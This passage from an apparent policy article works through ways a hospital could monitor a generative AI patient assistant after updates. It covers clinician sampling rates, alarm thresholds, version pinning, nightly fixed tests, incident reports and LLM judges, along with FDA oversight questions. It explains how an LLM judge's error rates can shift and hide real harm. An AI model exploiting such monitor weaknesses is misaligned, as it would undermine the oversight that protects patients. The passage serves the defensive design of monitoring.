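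That last promise gives the expert testers more of the standing that bank regulators consider necessary for effective challenge. A hospital could do the same by deciding, before each update, whose doubts would be enough to delay it.

### How long a monthly review takes

OpenAI noticed the problem in two days partly because ChatGPT had far more users than a hospital's assistant would. A hospital's patients might have 10,000 conversations with its assistant each month, of which clinicians review a random 400. If the assistant normally gives a harmful reply in 1% of conversations, the clinicians would expect to find about four. The hospital might investigate if they found 10 or more.

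Suppose an update then doubles the rate to 2%. The clinicians will find an average of eight harmful replies in each sample of 400, which is still below the threshold of 10. Each month, they have about a 28% chance of finding 10 or more, so the alarm will sound after about three and a half months on average (1 ÷ 0.28). By then, patients will have received roughly 350 more harmful replies than they would have under the old version.

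The hospital could lower the threshold or review more conversations:

| Alarm rule | False alarms per month at a 1% rate | Chance of an alarm per month at a 2% rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more in 400 | 0.8% | 28% | 3.5 months |
| 8 or more in 400 | 5% | 55% | 1.8 months |
| 27 or more in 1,600 | 0.7% | 84% | 1.2 months |

With the lower threshold, the hospital would investigate a false alarm about once every 20 months, which seems acceptable for halving the wait. The larger sample works even better but takes clinicians about 133 hours a month instead of 33. The hospital could also carry each month's excess forward, so that three months with eight harmful replies would trigger an alarm even though no single month would.

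Any of these rules would quickly catch a large increase in harmful replies. If the harmful rate jumped to 5%, clinicians reviewing 400 conversations would almost certainly find at least 10 harmful replies in the first month. Monthly review is poor at detecting small increases, which may matter more when updates are frequent. If the developer replaces the model every three months, a version with twice the normal rate of harm has a 37% chance of being replaced before it sets off the original alarm.

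The hospital can detect a problem sooner if it knows when the model changes. It can do all 1,600 reviews in the first week after an update instead of spreading them over four months. This gives it an 84% chance of catching the doubled rate within days, compared with 73% over four months of regular reviews.

### Pinning a version and rerunning tests

With version pinning, the developer keeps serving the version that the hospital tested until the hospital is ready to move to the next one. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes with their vendors. The hospital could also send only some patients to the new version at first. If it stopped after reviewing 1,600 conversations with a version that doubled the harmful rate, about 16 extra patients would have received a harmful reply, instead of 350. The hospital should also keep the old version available, because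 OpenAI could undo its update quickly only because it had an earlier version to return to.

Pinning works only until the developer retires the old model, which will happen eventually, probably on a schedule that suits its larger customers. Until then, the hospital misses any safety improvements in newer versions. Pinning also doesn't prevent problems caused by outdated leaflets, a broken database or a change in what patients ask. A hospital that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it has to maintain the model.

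Fixed tests can check whether the vendor is keeping its promise. Innolitics' founder proposed to the FDA in 2024 that a device maker rerun its performance test every night to catch unannounced changes by a cloud vendor. A computer can run the test cheaply, and because the questions stay the same, a clear change in the results must come from the system or its grader, not from a change in the patients. The threshold for an alarm must allow for ordinary variation between runs. If chance variation set off the alarm on 1% of nights, staff would investigate three or four false alarms a year.

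Nightly tests are better at showing that something has changed than at showing whether patients are worse off. The test set also becomes outdated, since it won't contain the questions that patients begin asking next winter. If staff keep adjusting the instructions until the assistant passes, its score will rise faster than the quality of its answers. The hospital therefore needs both fixed tests and reviews of real conversations. If reviewers find more failures while the test results stay steady, the most likely explanations are that patients are asking different things or that the test set misses the problem.

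### Incident reports and automated review

Incident reports cost little and can reveal kinds of harm that no tester imagined. They are a poor measure of how often harm happens, because a patient who received bad advice may never find out. If one harmful reply in 50 led to a report, a rise from 100 harmful replies a month to 200 would raise the number of reports from two to four, which could easily be chance. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for overseeing medical AI after release, likewise argues that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline doesn't count as a reportable event.

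Automated review can cover every conversation. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Suppose an LLM judge flags 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If it read all 10,000 conversations each month, it would flag about 575 at a harmful rate of 1% and about 650 at 2%. Most of those flags are false, but the increase is large compared with the usual month-to-month variation of about 23. The judge is much better at detecting a change in the harmful rate than at estimating the rate. An alarm with the same false-alarm rate as the clinicians' original one would have a 78% chance of catching the change in the first month.

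This works only while the judge's error rates stay constant, and an update to the assistant can change them. If the new version's writing style raises the share of sound replies the judge wrongly flags from 5% to about 5.8%, the hospital will see the same 75 extra flags with no extra harm. The judge could also miss more harmful replies after the update, which would hide a real increase. The hospital therefore has to recheck the judge after each update, and it should also pin the judge's version.

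### Less evidence before release and more after it

These methods are relevant to the most important question in the FDA's paper, which is whether the agency should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real use, and checking for drift.

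Innolitics argue enthusiastically for trading some testing before release for monitoring afterwards. A study done months before launch measures one version in one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company with no revenue yet. Monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted, and continues as long as the product is in use. Innolitics sell help with obtaining clearances and building test systems, so they have a financial interest in this argument. But the argument is stronger for general purpose models than for most devices, because trials of these models go out of date quickly and only real patients can show what they will ask.

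The drawback is that patients are exposed to the device while the evidence comes in. In the monthly review described above, an average of about 350 people received an extra harmful reply before an alarm, even though the hospital was monitoring conscientiously. Failures in rare emergencies are even harder to detect. If 1% of conversations describe an emergency, a random sample of 400 contains about four, so clinicians could wait years to learn that the assistant had begun to miss twice as many emergencies. Before launch, the hospital could test the assistant on 3,000 realistic emergencies without hurting anyone.

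A product already on sale is also harder to withdraw, because its maker depends on the revenue and hospitals have built their routines around it. Epic's original sepsis model stayed in use for years after the Michigan study.

Lenz, writing on the FDA Law Blog, points to existing guidance in which the FDA said that data gathered after release might allow it to authorize a device despite remaining questions about its effectiveness. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. She suggests that if it became more willing to do so for generative AI, it might also become more willing for other devices.

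The FDA also left open in its paper whether it has the power to enforce controls after release. Lenz thinks the suggestions about design and testing before release seem to fit existing processes, but those about control after release may need new authority. The current quality rules require new verification when a device's design changes, but a generative system can get worse without a design change. The FDA does have some power through PCCPs, but only over devices that have one. For those devices, Congress allowed it to require that makers meet performance requirements for changes under the plan and notify people if the device doesn't work as intended.

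Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, describes a research letter by Dabek and colleagues, who found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for, including a plan for notifying users. The FDA and most makers therefore have little experience with PCCPs. The low number doesn't prove that makers neglect monitoring, because some may have no changes planned that would need authorization.

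There is little direct evidence of how well anyone monitors existing AI devices, and what exists is not reassuring. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that gaps remain in monitoring these devices after deployment, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Its members would do much of the monitoring, which gives them a reason to complain but also firsthand knowledge. Malek, of the law firm Crowell & Moring, reported that in 2025 the FDA was still asking the public for practical ways to measure real-world performance, including which data to use and what should trigger a reassessment. Generative AI devices have no record to examine, since the FDA doesn't appear to have authorized any, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

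Replacing some testing before release with monitoring afterward looks reasonable for some functions and reckless for others. When the assistant explains what a statin is for, mistakes are usually mild, and clinicians will see plenty of examples in a month's sample. The hospital could launch that function on modest evidence if it had already decided what result would make it return to the previous version and who would give the order. When the assistant gives advice about chest pain, a single mistake can kill someone, and monthly samples contain too few cases to reveal a problem in time, so the hospital should add monitoring without reducing testing before release.

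The FDA also asks who should do the monitoring. The developer knows when the model changed but usually can't tell which patients were harmed, while the hospital can learn of some of the harm but may not know about the change. If the developer doesn't disclose its updates, a hospital that sees more harmful replies may spend weeks looking for the cause in its own leaflets and instructions.
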